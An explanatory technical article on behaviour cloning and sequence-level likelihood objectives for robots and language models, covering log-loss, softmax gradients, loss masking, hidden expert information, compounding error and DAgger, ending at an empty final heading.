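# Step-by-step behaviour cloning and sequence-level likelihood objectives

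## Policies, trajectories and log-probabilities

Behaviour cloning trains a model to act by imitating recorded behaviour. An expert performs a task while a log records the situation and the expert's action at every moment. A training program then adjusts the model until the model assigns high probability to the logged actions. Roboticists use this method to teach mechanical arms to reach and grasp. Developers of language models apply it to written answers and call it supervised fine-tuning.

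A training program can go through such a log one decision at a time and raise the probability of each recorded action separately. It then minimises a per-step loss, a sum or average with one term for each recorded decision. Alternatively, the program can score a whole attempt and use that score in the update for every action in the attempt. This is a sequence-level objective. Comparing the two requires a few definitions from reinforcement learning (the study of how machines learn from rewards) and a little mathematics.

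### State, action and policy

The state s is the information available when the machine makes a decision, and the action a is what it does next. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in state s. For each state, the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one.

In an experiment in *Humanoid Factors* (2026), people moved a robot's arm by hand while a recorder stored its joint angles 50 times a second. The team kept about 25 valid trials for each distance condition. The state is a short window of recent joint configurations (shoulder and elbow angles), and the action is the next configuration. The policy predicts the angles themselves. If it predicted changes in angle instead, small errors would add up to drift over a long movement.

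For text, the state is the prompt and all the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. A language model is already a policy because it outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary at every position.

A language model's state contains all the text so far, which is everything the model has to go on, whereas a single camera image can leave out information a robot needs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that a slipping cup and a firmly held one can look alike. The common remedy is to include history in the state. One walking robot in the survey uses its last 50 state-action pairs, about half a second, to estimate the terrain and its own load. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that enlarging the state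 enough can always make the present state sufficient for predicting what comes next. In imitation learning, however, a longer window can lead a policy to repeat the previous action instead of predicting the next one.

### The probability of a trajectory

A trajectory, τ, is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on). Its horizon, H, is the number of steps. A four-second reach recorded 50 times a second has a horizon of 200. DeepMind's *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) used recordings of pairs of people playing instruction games in a simulated playroom, with episodes that averaged 1,658 steps and ran to a maximum of 3,600. For a language model, the horizon is the number of tokens in the response. It varies because the response ends when the model emits an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit.

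The chain rule of probability breaks a trajectory's probability into factors. Something sets the initial state. Then, at each step, the policy supplies an action and the world supplies the next state:

p(τ) = p(s₀) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) × P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ)

Here ∏ₜ means the product over all steps from t = 0 to t = H − 1, and P is the transition probability, the chance that action aₜ in state sₜ leads to state sₜ₊₁. For the arm, P depends on the motors, friction and how the cup responds when a finger touches it, and usually nobody can write it down. For text, the next state is just the old text with the new token at its end, so every transition has probability one (Han and Hu, 2026, *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*). The probability of a response, given its prompt, is then just the product of its token probabilities.

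If a policy gives the three actions of a short trajectory probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, it contributes a factor of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36 to the trajectory's probability. One unlikely action makes the product small, however probable the others are.

### Why the losses use logarithms

The product of many small probabilities can become too small for a computer to represent. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, calculates an example using the nine-word sentence about the quick brown fox, treating each word as one token. A model that assigned equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 32,000 would give each word a probability of 0.00003125, and the sentence about 2.84 × 10⁻⁴¹. With two more words at the same probability, the product would round to zero in ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic.

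The logarithm turns the product into a sum, because log(xy) = log x + log y. All figures here use natural logarithms. Each of those nine words contributes −10.37, so the sentence's log-probability is about −93.4. Because the logarithm increases with its argument, the policy that maximises the log-probability of a record also maximises its probability.

Applied to a trajectory, this gives

log p(τ) = log p(s₀) + Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ) + Σₜ log P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ)

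where Σₜ is the sum over the steps. This is the trajectory log-likelihood. Training changes only the middle sum, because the policy's parameters appear nowhere else; the unknown physics of the arm drops out as soon as one differentiates with respect to those parameters. The middle sum is also, with its sign reversed, the total of the per-step losses that behaviour cloning minimises.

The range of the logarithm matters as much as its arithmetic. An action with probability one has log-probability zero, the maximum. As the probability shrinks towards zero, its logarithm falls without limit:

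| Probability p | log p |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.693 |
| 0.01 | −4.605 |
| 0.000001 | −13.816 |

Every tenfold drop in probability subtracts 2.303 from the natural log-probability, whether p falls from 0.5 to 0.05 or from one in a million to one in ten million, even though the second drop barely changes what the machine does.

When a robot's actions are continuous, such as joint angles, its policy assigns them a probability density. A density can exceed one, so its logarithm can be positive. The upper limit of zero on log-probabilities therefore applies only to discrete actions, such as tokens.

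### Behaviour cloning and its loss

Behaviour cloning is supervised learning with states as inputs and expert actions as the correct answers. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the procedure in a few lines: collect expert demonstrations, choose a model for the policy, choose a loss, and minimise the loss over the model's parameters. The usual loss is the average negative log-probability of the recorded actions,

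L = −(1/N) Σ log π(a|s)

where the sum runs over all N recorded pairs of state and action. If the policy gave every recorded action probability one, L would be zero. For the three-step trajectory above it is (0.105 + 0.693 + 0.223)/3, or about 0.34.

With continuous actions, the same formula often appears as a squared error. If the policy is a normal distribution of fixed width around a predicted mean angle, then −log π(a|s) equals the squared distance between the predicted and recorded angles, times a constant, plus another constant. Minimising the squared error is therefore equivalent to minimising −log π(a|s).

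Even a perfect imitator can have a loss above zero. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) notes that maximising the likelihood of the recorded actions is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human's policy and the robot's. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. When it reaches zero, the remaining loss comes from the expert's own variability. If an expert passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, the lowest possible average loss at that decision is 0.693, which a policy reaches by matching the expert exactly. A loss that stops falling is therefore weak evidence that training has failed.

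Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues (2026), in *LeRobot*, an open-source library for robot learning, point out that behaviour cloning from human demonstrations removes the need to design a reward and reduces the risk of letting a robot explore by trial and error. They report that users of one small model, ACT, can get well-performing policies from as few as 50 real-world trajectories, though only for a single task under fixed conditions.

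Supervised fine-tuning of a language model is the same procedure. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) writes the fine-tuning loss as the average of −log π(a|s) over pairs drawn from a fixed dataset, where the state is the preceding text and the action is the correct next token. This loss is identical to L. Patel observes that the original training of a language model on large amounts of general text also uses this loss; fine-tuning uses a smaller and better dataset. Developers who want the model to learn answers and not questions start the sum at the first token of the answer.

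For both the robot and the language model, the states come from the recorded demonstrations. When the program scores the fifth word of a demonstration, it conditions on the four words the expert wrote, even if the model would have written different ones. This makes training efficient. Han and Hu note that a single pass through the network yields the probabilities of all the tokens in a given response, whereas the network has to generate a response one token at a time.

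### The softmax and its gradient

Before a network outputs probabilities it computes one unrestricted number per action, the logit, z. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

π(a) = exp(zₐ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The notation omits the state because it is fixed here. Exponentiating the logits makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to one. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to all of them has no effect.

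To see what raising log π(a) does to the logits, take the logarithm of both sides:

log π(a) = zₐ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Now differentiate. The first term contributes 1 for the chosen action's own logit and 0 for any other. The derivative of the second term with respect to any logit zⱼ is exp(zⱼ) divided by the total, which is π(j) itself. So the gradient of log π(a) is

- 1 − π(a) with respect to the logit of the chosen action a,
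- −π(j) with respect to the logit of every other action j.

*Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) derives the same result for the fine-tuning loss, −log π(a), so every sign is reversed.

Suppose that after "The quick brown fox" a toy model has only three possible tokens, "runs", "jumps" and "sleeps", with logits 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives them probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the recorded word is "jumps", the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the logits is +0.755 for "jumps", −0.665 for "runs" and −0.090 for "sleeps". These components add up to zero, and the more probable of the two other tokens has the larger negative component. Adding this gradient to the logits once, with a step size of 1, raises the probability of "jumps" from 0.245 to 0.551 and lowers "runs" from 0.665 to 0.362 and "sleeps" from 0.090 to 0.087.

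The update also shrinks as the probability of the chosen action rises. At π(a) = 0.99 the gradient on the chosen logit is only 0.01, and at probability one it is zero. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* shows this in training, where gradients shrank as the probabilities of the target tokens rose. The gradient also stays bounded when π(a) is small. The slope of log π(a) with respect to π(a) is 1/π(a), which reaches a million at π(a) = 0.000001, but the derivative of the softmax contributes a factor of π(a) that cancels it, so the gradient on any logit is at most one in magnitude. In a real network the logits cannot move independently because they depend on weights that all states share, so an update for one sentence can change the probabilities in another.

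### Reward, return and advantage

Demonstrations do not include scores, but objectives that use outcomes need a reward, r, which is a number attached to each step. For the arm, the reward might be 1 when the cup reaches the shelf and 0 at every other step. For a language model, Han and Hu set the reward to 0 at every token except the last, which receives the score of the complete response.

The return from step t is the sum of rewards from that step onwards:

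Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99, and a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so discounting favours speed. For text, γ is usually 1, so if the only reward comes at the end, every token in a response, useful or not, has the same return.

The advantage corrects for how good the situation already was. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s when the policy acts as it normally does, and Q(s, a) the expected return if it takes action a first and then carries on as normal. The advantage is

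A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose the arm grips a cup by the handle half the time and by the rim half the time. The handle grip succeeds in 90% of attempts and the rim grip in 30%. With a reward of 1 for success, V is 0.6, so the handle grip has an advantage of +0.3 and the rim grip −0.3. The average advantage, weighted by the policy's probabilities, is always zero, so some actions must have a negative advantage unless all are equally good. A next token has an advantage in the same sense, but estimating it is harder because, as Han and Hu note, it would require learning a value for partial responses.

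Outcome-based training uses the same log-probabilities as cloning. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* compares the two objectives. Fine-tuning averages log π(a|s) over the expert's actions, while the basic policy-gradient method of reinforcement learning multiplies log π(a|s) by the estimated advantage and averages the product over the model's own actions. Cloning thus gives every recorded action a weight of one. When the advantage is negative, policy-gradient training lowers the action's log-probability, which has no lower bound.

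## What step-by-step training keeps and what it loses

Behaviour cloning scores each recorded decision separately. If the loss function is the negative log-probability, summing it over the steps produces the same updates as using the log-likelihood of whole trajectories, so separate scoring does not ignore the connections between decisions in one attempt. What training does lose depends on other choices, such as what the policy receives as input, what the expert knew, how the loss function counts an error, where the training states come from, and whether anybody recorded the result.

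### Two objectives with one gradient

Let θ be the policy's adjustable parameters and ∇ the gradient with respect to them. The initial-state and transition terms of the trajectory log-likelihood do not contain θ, so their gradients are zero, which leaves

∇ log p(τ) = Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

The gradient of the summed cloning loss is the negative of the gradient of the sequence log-likelihood, so gradient descent on the loss is the same as gradient ascent on the log-likelihood. This still holds when both are summed over many trajectories.

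Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that minimising the log-loss at each step limits how far the learner's distribution over whole trajectories can be from the expert's. The proof uses the fact that cloning with the log-loss is maximum likelihood estimation of the expert's trajectory distribution. If the expert belongs to a finite class of policies, then with probability at least 1 − δ the squared Hellinger distance (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the expert's trajectories and the learner's is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and n is the number of demonstrations. With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.02.

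The same split makes it possible to learn a policy and a transition model separately from one set of logged trajectories. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, fit the policy by maximising the sum of log π and the transition model by maximising the sum of log P. The sums share no parameters, so maximising each one separately also maximises the full trajectory likelihood.

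The equality holds for the plain sum, or for the sum divided by one constant for the whole dataset. Dividing each trajectory's sum by that trajectory's own length gives a different objective. Suppose an expert stops after one step half the time and after ten steps otherwise. Length-averaging gives the decision to stop after one step a weight of 1 and the decision to continue a weight of 1/10, so the policy learns to stop after one step with probability 0.91 instead of 0.5.

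### Text the policy did not write

The proof requires transition probabilities that do not depend on θ. A robot's physics meets this condition automatically, but training a language model that uses tools can violate it. When such an agent searches the web, its log is a single string of tokens in which the agent's queries alternate with the search engine's results. The results are part of the next state, but the network can assign a probability to any token, so a carelessly written training program will add the results' log-probabilities, which depend on θ, to the loss. The program then trains a policy and a model of the search engine in the same weights. If a turn has 50 query tokens and 500 result tokens, 91% of the terms in its loss come from text the agent did not choose.

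The remedy is a mask, a list with a 1 for every token the policy wrote and a 0 for every token the environment inserted. The program multiplies each token's loss by its mask entry. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, applies this rule to both supervised and policy-gradient losses. It recommends building the mask segment by segment as the trajectory grows, because reconstructing the boundaries afterwards from a tokenizer's output is error-prone. It also recommends halting if the mask and the token list differ in length, or if no policy token is left in the loss.

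Masked text stays in the input. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trains a model to query databases and masks the rows that each query returns. The model can use these rows in later turns, but they are excluded from the loss and from the importance ratio (the probability of the recorded behaviour under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it). Without the mask, training would reward the model for memorising the contents of particular databases, when the aim is to teach it to inspect any database.

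Some developers want the agent to predict its environment as well. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) adds a separate loss for this. It argues that −log p, where p is the predicted probability of the observed token, is poorly suited to observations because many of their tokens are noise. It uses 1 − p instead, which shrinks the gradient on that token's logit from 1 − p to p(1 − p). For an unpredictable token with p = 0.01, the gradient falls from 0.99 to 0.0099. Keeping this loss separate leaves the policy's likelihood objective unchanged.

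### Left at every step or right at every step

With the mask in place, the two objectives are equal for every policy, including policies that cannot do the task. Suppose, for example, that in each attempt an expert goes either left at every step or right at every step, with equal probability. Any sequence that mixes the two directions fails. All observations are identical, and the policy isn't given the step number.

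Take H = 2, so that the recorded attempts are left-left and right-right in equal numbers. A memoryless policy has a single adjustable number, the probability p of going left. Its expected loss per trajectory is

−½ × 2 log p − ½ × 2 log(1 − p) = −log[p(1 − p)]

The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2, so training yields a 50/50 policy with a loss of 2 log 2 = 1.386. A policy that remembers its first action can choose it with probability 1/2 and then repeat it with probability 1, for a loss of log 2 + 0 = 0.693.

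The gap of log 2 is the mutual information between the two steps, which measures how much knowing one step reduces the uncertainty about the other. Each step alone has an entropy of log 2, and so does the pair, because only two sequences occur and they are equally likely. The mutual information is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy: log 2 + log 2 − log 2 = log 2. Every further step adds log 2 to the memoryless policy's loss and does not change the other policy's loss. At H = 10, the losses are 6.931 and 0.693.

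The 50/50 policy succeeds when all H steps go the same way, which has probability 2 × (1/2)^H, or 50% at H = 2 and about 0.2% at H = 10. A memoryless policy that always goes left succeeds every time, but it assigns probability zero to half of the recorded trajectories, so its log-likelihood on the data is minus infinity.

| Policy | Loss at H = 2 | Success at H = 2 | Success at H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
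| Memoryless, p = 0.5 | 1.386 | 50% | 0.2% |
| Memoryless, p = 0.7 | 1.561 | 58% | 2.8% |
| Memoryless, p = 0.9 | 2.408 | 82% | 34.9% |
| Memoryless, p = 0.99 | 4.615 | 98% | 90.4% |
| Memoryless, p = 1 | infinite | 100% | 100% |
| With memory | 0.693 | 100% | 100% |

Among the memoryless policies, those with higher loss succeed more often. At H = 2 the probability of success is p² + (1 − p)². Its derivative, 4p − 2, changes from negative to positive at p = 1/2, so success is least likely there. Maximum likelihood training gives p = 1/2, which is therefore the worst memoryless policy. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out demonstrations would lead to the same policy.

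Replacing the per-step loss with the log-probability of the whole trajectory would not help, because it is the same function of p, so the same value of p is best. Sequence likelihood cannot recover behaviour that the policy is unable to represent, so the developer has to change the policy or train on something other than likelihood.

One way to change the policy is to give it more history. In general, omitting history raises the policy's minimum loss at a given step by the mutual information between the expert's action and the omitted history, given what the policy does receive. History therefore matters only if it helps predict the expert's action beyond what the policy already receives. *Quantization-Free Autoregressive Action Transformer* (Sheebaelhamd, Tschannen and colleagues, 2025) allows for demonstrators whose actions depend on several past states, and its robot policy takes a window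 of past states, but not past actions, as input. Past actions can usually be inferred from the states of a moving arm, but not from those in the left-or-right example, where a window of a thousand identical observations would leave the policy at 50/50.

Another way is a hidden variable that the policy draws once and keeps. Let z be left or right with equal probability, and let every step follow z. The probability of a trajectory is then an average over z:

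p(a₁, …, a_H) = Σ_z p(z) ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ, z)

In this example, both recorded sequences have probability 1/2 and the loss is log 2 at any horizon, although the policy never conditions on the previous step. The logarithm of a sum of products does not split into one term per step, so here the sequence likelihood is a different objective from the per-step loss. *CompILE* (Kipf, Li and colleagues, 2019) trains policies of this kind. It divides a demonstration into segments, infers a code z for each segment, and uses a single policy that acts differently under different codes. The difference comes from the larger policy class, which now includes policies that keep to one choice over many steps.

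### An expert who knew more than the learner

The information a policy lacks may also be missing from the log. Suppose a technician learns by telephone which of two valves is stuck, then repairs it while a recorder runs. Valve A is the stuck one 70% of the time. The recordings show the technician's actions and the control panel, which looks the same in both cases. Cloning produces a policy that repairs A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, so it picks the right valve with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Always choosing A would be right 70% of the time. If a correct repair scores 1 and a telephone call deducts 0.1, calling first scores 0.9. But the recorder started after the call, so the log contains no calls and the cloned policy never makes one.

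Two papers on distillation (training one model to match another's output probabilities) derive the general rule. Let u be what only the expert knows, and let q(a|s, u) be the expert's policy. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, and Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, prove that the best learner without access to u is the average of the expert's policies over the possible values of u:

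q̄(a|s) = Σ_u P(u|s) q(a|s, u)

To prove this, write the log-ratio between the expert and any policy π as log(q/q̄) + log(q̄/π) and take expectations. The first part does not contain π. It equals the mutual information between a and u given s, and no amount of training removes it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q̄ to π, which reaches zero when π equals q̄. The cloning loss on sampled actions has one more term, the expert's own variability:

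expected loss = expert's variability + I(a; u|s) + KL(q̄ ‖ π)

For the valves, the technician's variability is zero and the hidden information is 0.611. A developer cannot tell from a loss of 0.611 alone whether the technician behaved randomly or knew something missing from the recordings.

*Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, an essay from the GPT-3 era, explains that sampling an action from the averaged policy q̄ is equivalent to sampling the missing fact u from P(u|s) and then an action from q(a|s, u). The cloned policy thus behaves as if it had guessed the fact and then acted with the confidence of an expert who had observed it. A demonstrator with better common sense than the clone asks few questions, and the clone asks equally few, although it needs to ask more. Putting everything the demonstrator knew into the context would fix this in principle, but in practice much of that knowledge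 stays implicit, and nothing in the policy's behaviour shows when something has been left out.

The essay also covers the reverse case, in which the model knows more than its demonstrators. The model will imitate their requests for information it does not need, and then make their inferior decision anyway. The missing information can also be the result of a calculation. If the demonstrator is better at mental arithmetic than the clone, the clone will use a calculator too seldom, even though both see the same numbers. The essay attributes the false statements of GPT-2 and GPT-3 partly to this mechanism, but it offers no experiment that separates this cause from others.

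In *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents attempt household tasks, online shopping and grid puzzles with a written guide, called a skill, in their prompt. They then fine-tuned the same models on the successful attempts with the guide removed. The trained agents cited guidance that was no longer there in 12.2–46.0% of test trajectories, compared with at most 2.2% for agents fine-tuned with the guide left in the training input. An automatic auditor flagged these citations, and human checkers agreed with it on 255 of 260 sampled flags. Telling the teacher, the model working with the guide, not to mention it raised the share of demonstrations with such references from 38.9% to 51.9% on 1,000 household tasks, partly because some outputs cited the prohibition itself.

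When tested without the guide, the agents trained with it removed also completed more tasks than those trained with it present, by 3.8 to 8.0 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task. The hidden guide had supplied a useful strategy along with false references to its source, and training with the log-loss taught the agents both. Liu and colleagues separate the two with a detector. For each token, it compares the log-probability with and without the guide in the prompt to estimate how strongly the token depends on the guide. Because a guide also makes sensible plans more probable, the detector also uses the network's internal representation of the sentence. Masking the loss on the sentences it selects cut the false references by 72.5–94.6% while preserving task success. With the smaller model on the shopping task, the share of trajectories containing them fell from 46.0%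 to 3.4%.

Stated confidence is harder to interpret. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that a teacher with the answer in its prompt passes on certainty that the student has no grounds for. They study on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an attempt and the teacher supplies target probabilities for each token. After one such method, an 8-billion-parameter model's average stated confidence on science questions rose from 0.897 to 0.972, while its accuracy rose from 31.0% to 49.1%, so the gap narrowed from 58.7 points to 48.1. The model was already badly overconfident before distillation, so these figures are better evidence that distillation pushes confidence towards one than that it causes the overconfidence. Replacing the confidence statements in the training text with the student's own measured success rate lowered average confidence to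 0.382, which was 11.8 points below the resulting model's accuracy.

How much a hidden fact matters depends on whether it changes the right action. Hossain and colleagues cut off a 1.7-billion-parameter model's attempts at mathematics problems partway and had the model finish them. When the original attempt had failed, 77% of continuations were correct with a reference solution in the prompt and 37% without one. When the original attempt had succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. A teacher with the solution is thus easiest to imitate where the student was already doing well. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this literature, proposes a rough ranking on similar grounds, in which information is riskier to give to the teacher alone the more it presupposes the solution. The review also reports that the same information can harm models trained to reason at length and help ordinary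 instruction-following models.

Feng and colleagues show that a student can learn nothing from a teacher that always succeeds, using an example closely related to the left-or-right one. A string succeeds only if all its bits are identical. The student writes T independent fair bits, so it succeeds with probability 2^(1−T). The teacher has the student's finished string in its prompt and outputs the last bit of that string at every position, so it always succeeds. But the student trains on the beginnings of its own strings, and those random bits carry no information about the last one. The average target at every position is therefore 50/50, which is what the student already does, and even unlimited memory would not help. If the student had instead cloned strings that the teacher wrote, it could have predicted every later bit from the first.

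### When history misleads

In the left-or-right example the expert's hidden choice is arbitrary, so a clone with memory can succeed by choosing at random and sticking to its choice. With a stuck valve, only one choice is right, and memory can do harm. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) demonstrate this in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* with a five-armed slot machine. One arm is correct throughout an episode. The expert knows which one and pulls it 80% of the time. After each pull a signal indicates whether the arm was correct, but it is wrong 30% of the time. The learner has the full history of pulls and signals, which is enough to find the correct arm eventually.

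The policy computed for ideal cloning picked an arm at random and kept pulling it, so after 2,000 steps it still did no better than chance, one in five. It gets stuck because it applies Bayes' rule as if the expert had made its earlier pulls. In the training data, a pull is strong evidence about the correct arm, because the expert pulls the correct arm with probability 0.8 and each wrong arm with probability 0.05, a ratio of 16 to 1. A negative signal is weaker evidence, since it has probability 0.3 if the pulled arm is correct and 0.7 if it is wrong. Suppose the policy pulls an arm at random and receives a negative signal. Treating the pull as the expert's raises its probability that the arm is correct from 0.20 to 0.63, whereas treating the pull as its own uninformed guess would lower that probability to 0.10.

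Training on the expert's log cannot correct this error, because every pull in the log comes from someone who knows the answer. To correct it, the learner has to act in the environment during training, so that its histories contain its own guesses. Swamy and colleagues found that methods that do this matched the expert wherever the signals carried any information. On several simulated robot tasks with a hidden variable, cloning did worse when it had access to history.

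### How the loss counts an error

The discussion so far applies to the log-loss, and other per-step losses discard different information. The simplest, the indicator loss, counts the steps at which the policy's action differs from the expert's. If an expert goes left 60% of the time and right 40%, minimising the log-loss reproduces that split, while minimising the expected indicator loss gives a policy that always goes left and so loses the expert's variability.

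Foster and colleagues show that the difference matters even for a deterministic expert. Their guarantee for indicator-loss cloning is worse than their guarantee for the log-loss by a factor proportional to the horizon. The indicator loss counts average errors per step, whereas the log-loss controls whole trajectories. The comparison assumes realizability, meaning that the policy class contains the expert. Without that assumption, the ranking can change. For a memoryless policy in the left-or-right example, the expected share of mismatches is p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2 for every p. The indicator loss is therefore the same for the useless 50/50 policy and the perfect policy of always going left, while the log-loss is lowest for the 50/50 policy.

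Squared error causes a further problem when actions are continuous. If the expert's first step is equally likely to be left (−1) or right (+1), the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is 0, straight ahead, which the expert never did. This happens because minimising squared error amounts to fitting a normal distribution, which has only one peak. The policy of Sheebaelhamd and colleagues outputs a mixture of several normal distributions, which can put one peak on each side.

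### States and outcomes that the log leaves out

The cloning loss has terms only for states the expert visited. Two policies that agree in all those states therefore have the same loss, even if one recovers from a mistake and the other drives the robot arm into the table. The trajectory log-likelihood is the same sum, so it doesn't distinguish them either. How much such mistakes compound over a long attempt depends on the task and the policy class. Data from the learner's own attempts can cover states the expert didn't visit, if an expert or a teacher model is available to label them.

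The log also doesn't show whether the recorded behaviour was good. Suppose 30 of 100 recorded attempts from the same starting state failed. A policy that reproduces the distribution of these attempts perfectly will achieve the highest possible likelihood and still fail 30% of the time. Discarding the failures before training solves this problem, but a successful attempt can still contain bad steps. Liu and colleagues used only successful demonstrations, yet between 18.3% and 75.4% of them, depending on the model and the task, contained references that became false once the guide was gone.

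Likelihood also rewards a policy for reproducing noise in the demonstrations, such as the tremor in a demonstrator's hand. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues found that sampling from their fitted distribution produced jittery movements when the demonstrations were noisy. Shrinking the variance of each component at test time made the distribution describe the demonstrations less accurately, but it raised success by 7% in a simulated kitchen and by 6.5% in a block-pushing task.

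Training on outcomes adds the missing information about whether an attempt succeeded, but the result still depends on the starting policy. With a reward of 1 for success, the memoryless policy in the left-or-right example has an expected return of p² + (1 − p)² at H = 2. Gradient ascent on this return moves the policy towards always going left if p starts above 1/2, and towards always going right if p starts below it. Cloning ends at exactly p = 1/2, where the slope is zero, so only the randomness of sampled attempts can start the policy moving.

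## When plain behaviour cloning is enough

Sooner or later a cloned policy takes an action the expert would not have taken. It may then reach a state absent from the recordings, where its next action is more likely to be wrong. Researchers call this compounding error. The usual example is a car that drifts towards the verge, where no demonstrator ever drove. If such errors accumulate over a long attempt, recordings are not enough, and the developer needs something more expensive, such as an expert who stays available during training. Theoretical work since 2024 gives fairly exact conditions under which recordings suffice.

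### The quadratic bound and DAgger

The classical analysis comes from a 2010 paper by Ross and Bagnell, whose argument Foster and colleagues restate. Suppose the expert and the clone are both deterministic, and let ε be the share of steps, averaged over the expert's own trajectories, at which the clone would choose a different action. The chance of at least one disagreement along a trajectory of H steps is then at most Hε. The clone earns the same reward as the expert if there is no disagreement, and otherwise the analysis assumes the worst case, in which the clone loses the entire reward of the attempt. If R is the largest possible total reward, the expected loss is at most RHε. When each step can earn up to 1, R equals H and the bound becomes H²ε.

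With ε = 0.001, the clone could lose 10 of a possible 100 points at H = 100, and all 1,000 points at H = 1,000. Ross and Bagnell found a three-state problem in which the loss grows this fast. The worst case is when the clone makes its errors early. If it averages 0.001 disagreements per step over 100 steps, it could choose the wrong first action in 10% of attempts. If nothing can undo that action, it earns nothing in those attempts.

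DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, collects training states by running the learner's current policy instead of relying only on the expert's demonstrations. The expert then states what it would have done in every state the learner visited. These answers become training data for the next policy, and the cycle repeats. If the learner drifts towards the edge of the road, the new data show the expert steering back.

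How much DAgger improves on cloning depends on how easily the expert can repair a mistake. Let μ be the most expected return that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide, empty road μ is small, but beside a cliff it can be as large as R. For n episodes and a finite class Π of candidate policies, Foster and colleagues give a bound for DAgger proportional to μH log|Π|/n, and their bound for cloning with the indicator loss has R in place of μ. With a reward at every step, DAgger's bound therefore grows in proportion to H on the wide road and to H² beside the cliff.

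### A bound without the horizon

The classical argument takes the average error per step and multiplies it by H to bound the error over a whole trajectory. With the log-loss, this multiplication is unnecessary because Foster and colleagues prove a bound of 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n on the squared Hellinger distance that already applies to whole trajectories and does not contain H.

For two distributions P and Q over trajectories τ, the squared Hellinger distance is

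D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))² = 2 − 2 Σ √(P(τ)Q(τ))

where the sum runs over all trajectories. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when no trajectory is possible under both. A choice with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 is at a squared distance of 0.02 from one with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. That is also roughly the value of the bound in the earlier example with 1,000 candidate policies and 1,000 demonstrations.

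To prove this, let p* be the expert's trajectory distribution and p that of another policy in the class.

1. Average √(p/p*) over the expert's trajectories. The result is Σ √(p × p*), which equals 1 − D²/2.
2. The n demonstrations are independent, so the average of the product of these square roots is (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−nD²/2).
3. Maximum likelihood can prefer the other policy to the expert only if this product is at least 1. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average m reaches 1 with probability at most m. So the wrong policy wins with probability at most exp(−nD²/2).
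4. Adding up over all candidates, some policy at squared distance D² or more wins with probability at most |Π| exp(−nD²/2). Setting this equal to δ, the allowed chance of failure, and solving for D² gives the bound.

Each demonstration counts as a single sample, however many steps it has. The unknown transition probabilities cancel in the ratio p/p*. The square root also keeps the averages finite when the log-probabilities are unbounded.

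A small distance between trajectories implies a small loss of reward. Foster and colleagues show that, if the expert is deterministic, the learner's expected return is at most 4R × D² below the expert's. In the example, with a reward of 1 for success, the clone's success rate is at most 8 percentage points lower than the expert's, whether the task has 10 steps or 10,000.

This result holds despite the risk of unfamiliar states because the proof uses the probability that the two policies disagree at least once during an attempt. That probability is the same whether the expert or the learner is acting, since both follow the same path until they first disagree. So a learner that agrees with the expert at every step of nearly all expert trajectories will rarely leave them when it acts.

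The indicator loss can do as well as the log-loss when every policy in the class is deterministic and training reaches zero mismatches. No recorded trajectory then contains a mismatch, and the same kind of bound follows. But if training leaves an average of ε mismatches per step, the loss of reward can again be as large as RHε. With the log-loss, a leftover excess of ε adds only a multiple of Rε.

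The units in this comparison differ, because the theorem uses the log-loss excess per trajectory, whereas training software usually reports an average per token. An excess of 0.001 per token over a 1,000-token answer is an excess of 1 per trajectory, which adds 2 to the bound on D². Since D² can never exceed 2, the bound then guarantees nothing. Longer trajectories therefore need a smaller excess per token for the same guarantee, even when the bound is horizon-independent.

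### What the bound requires

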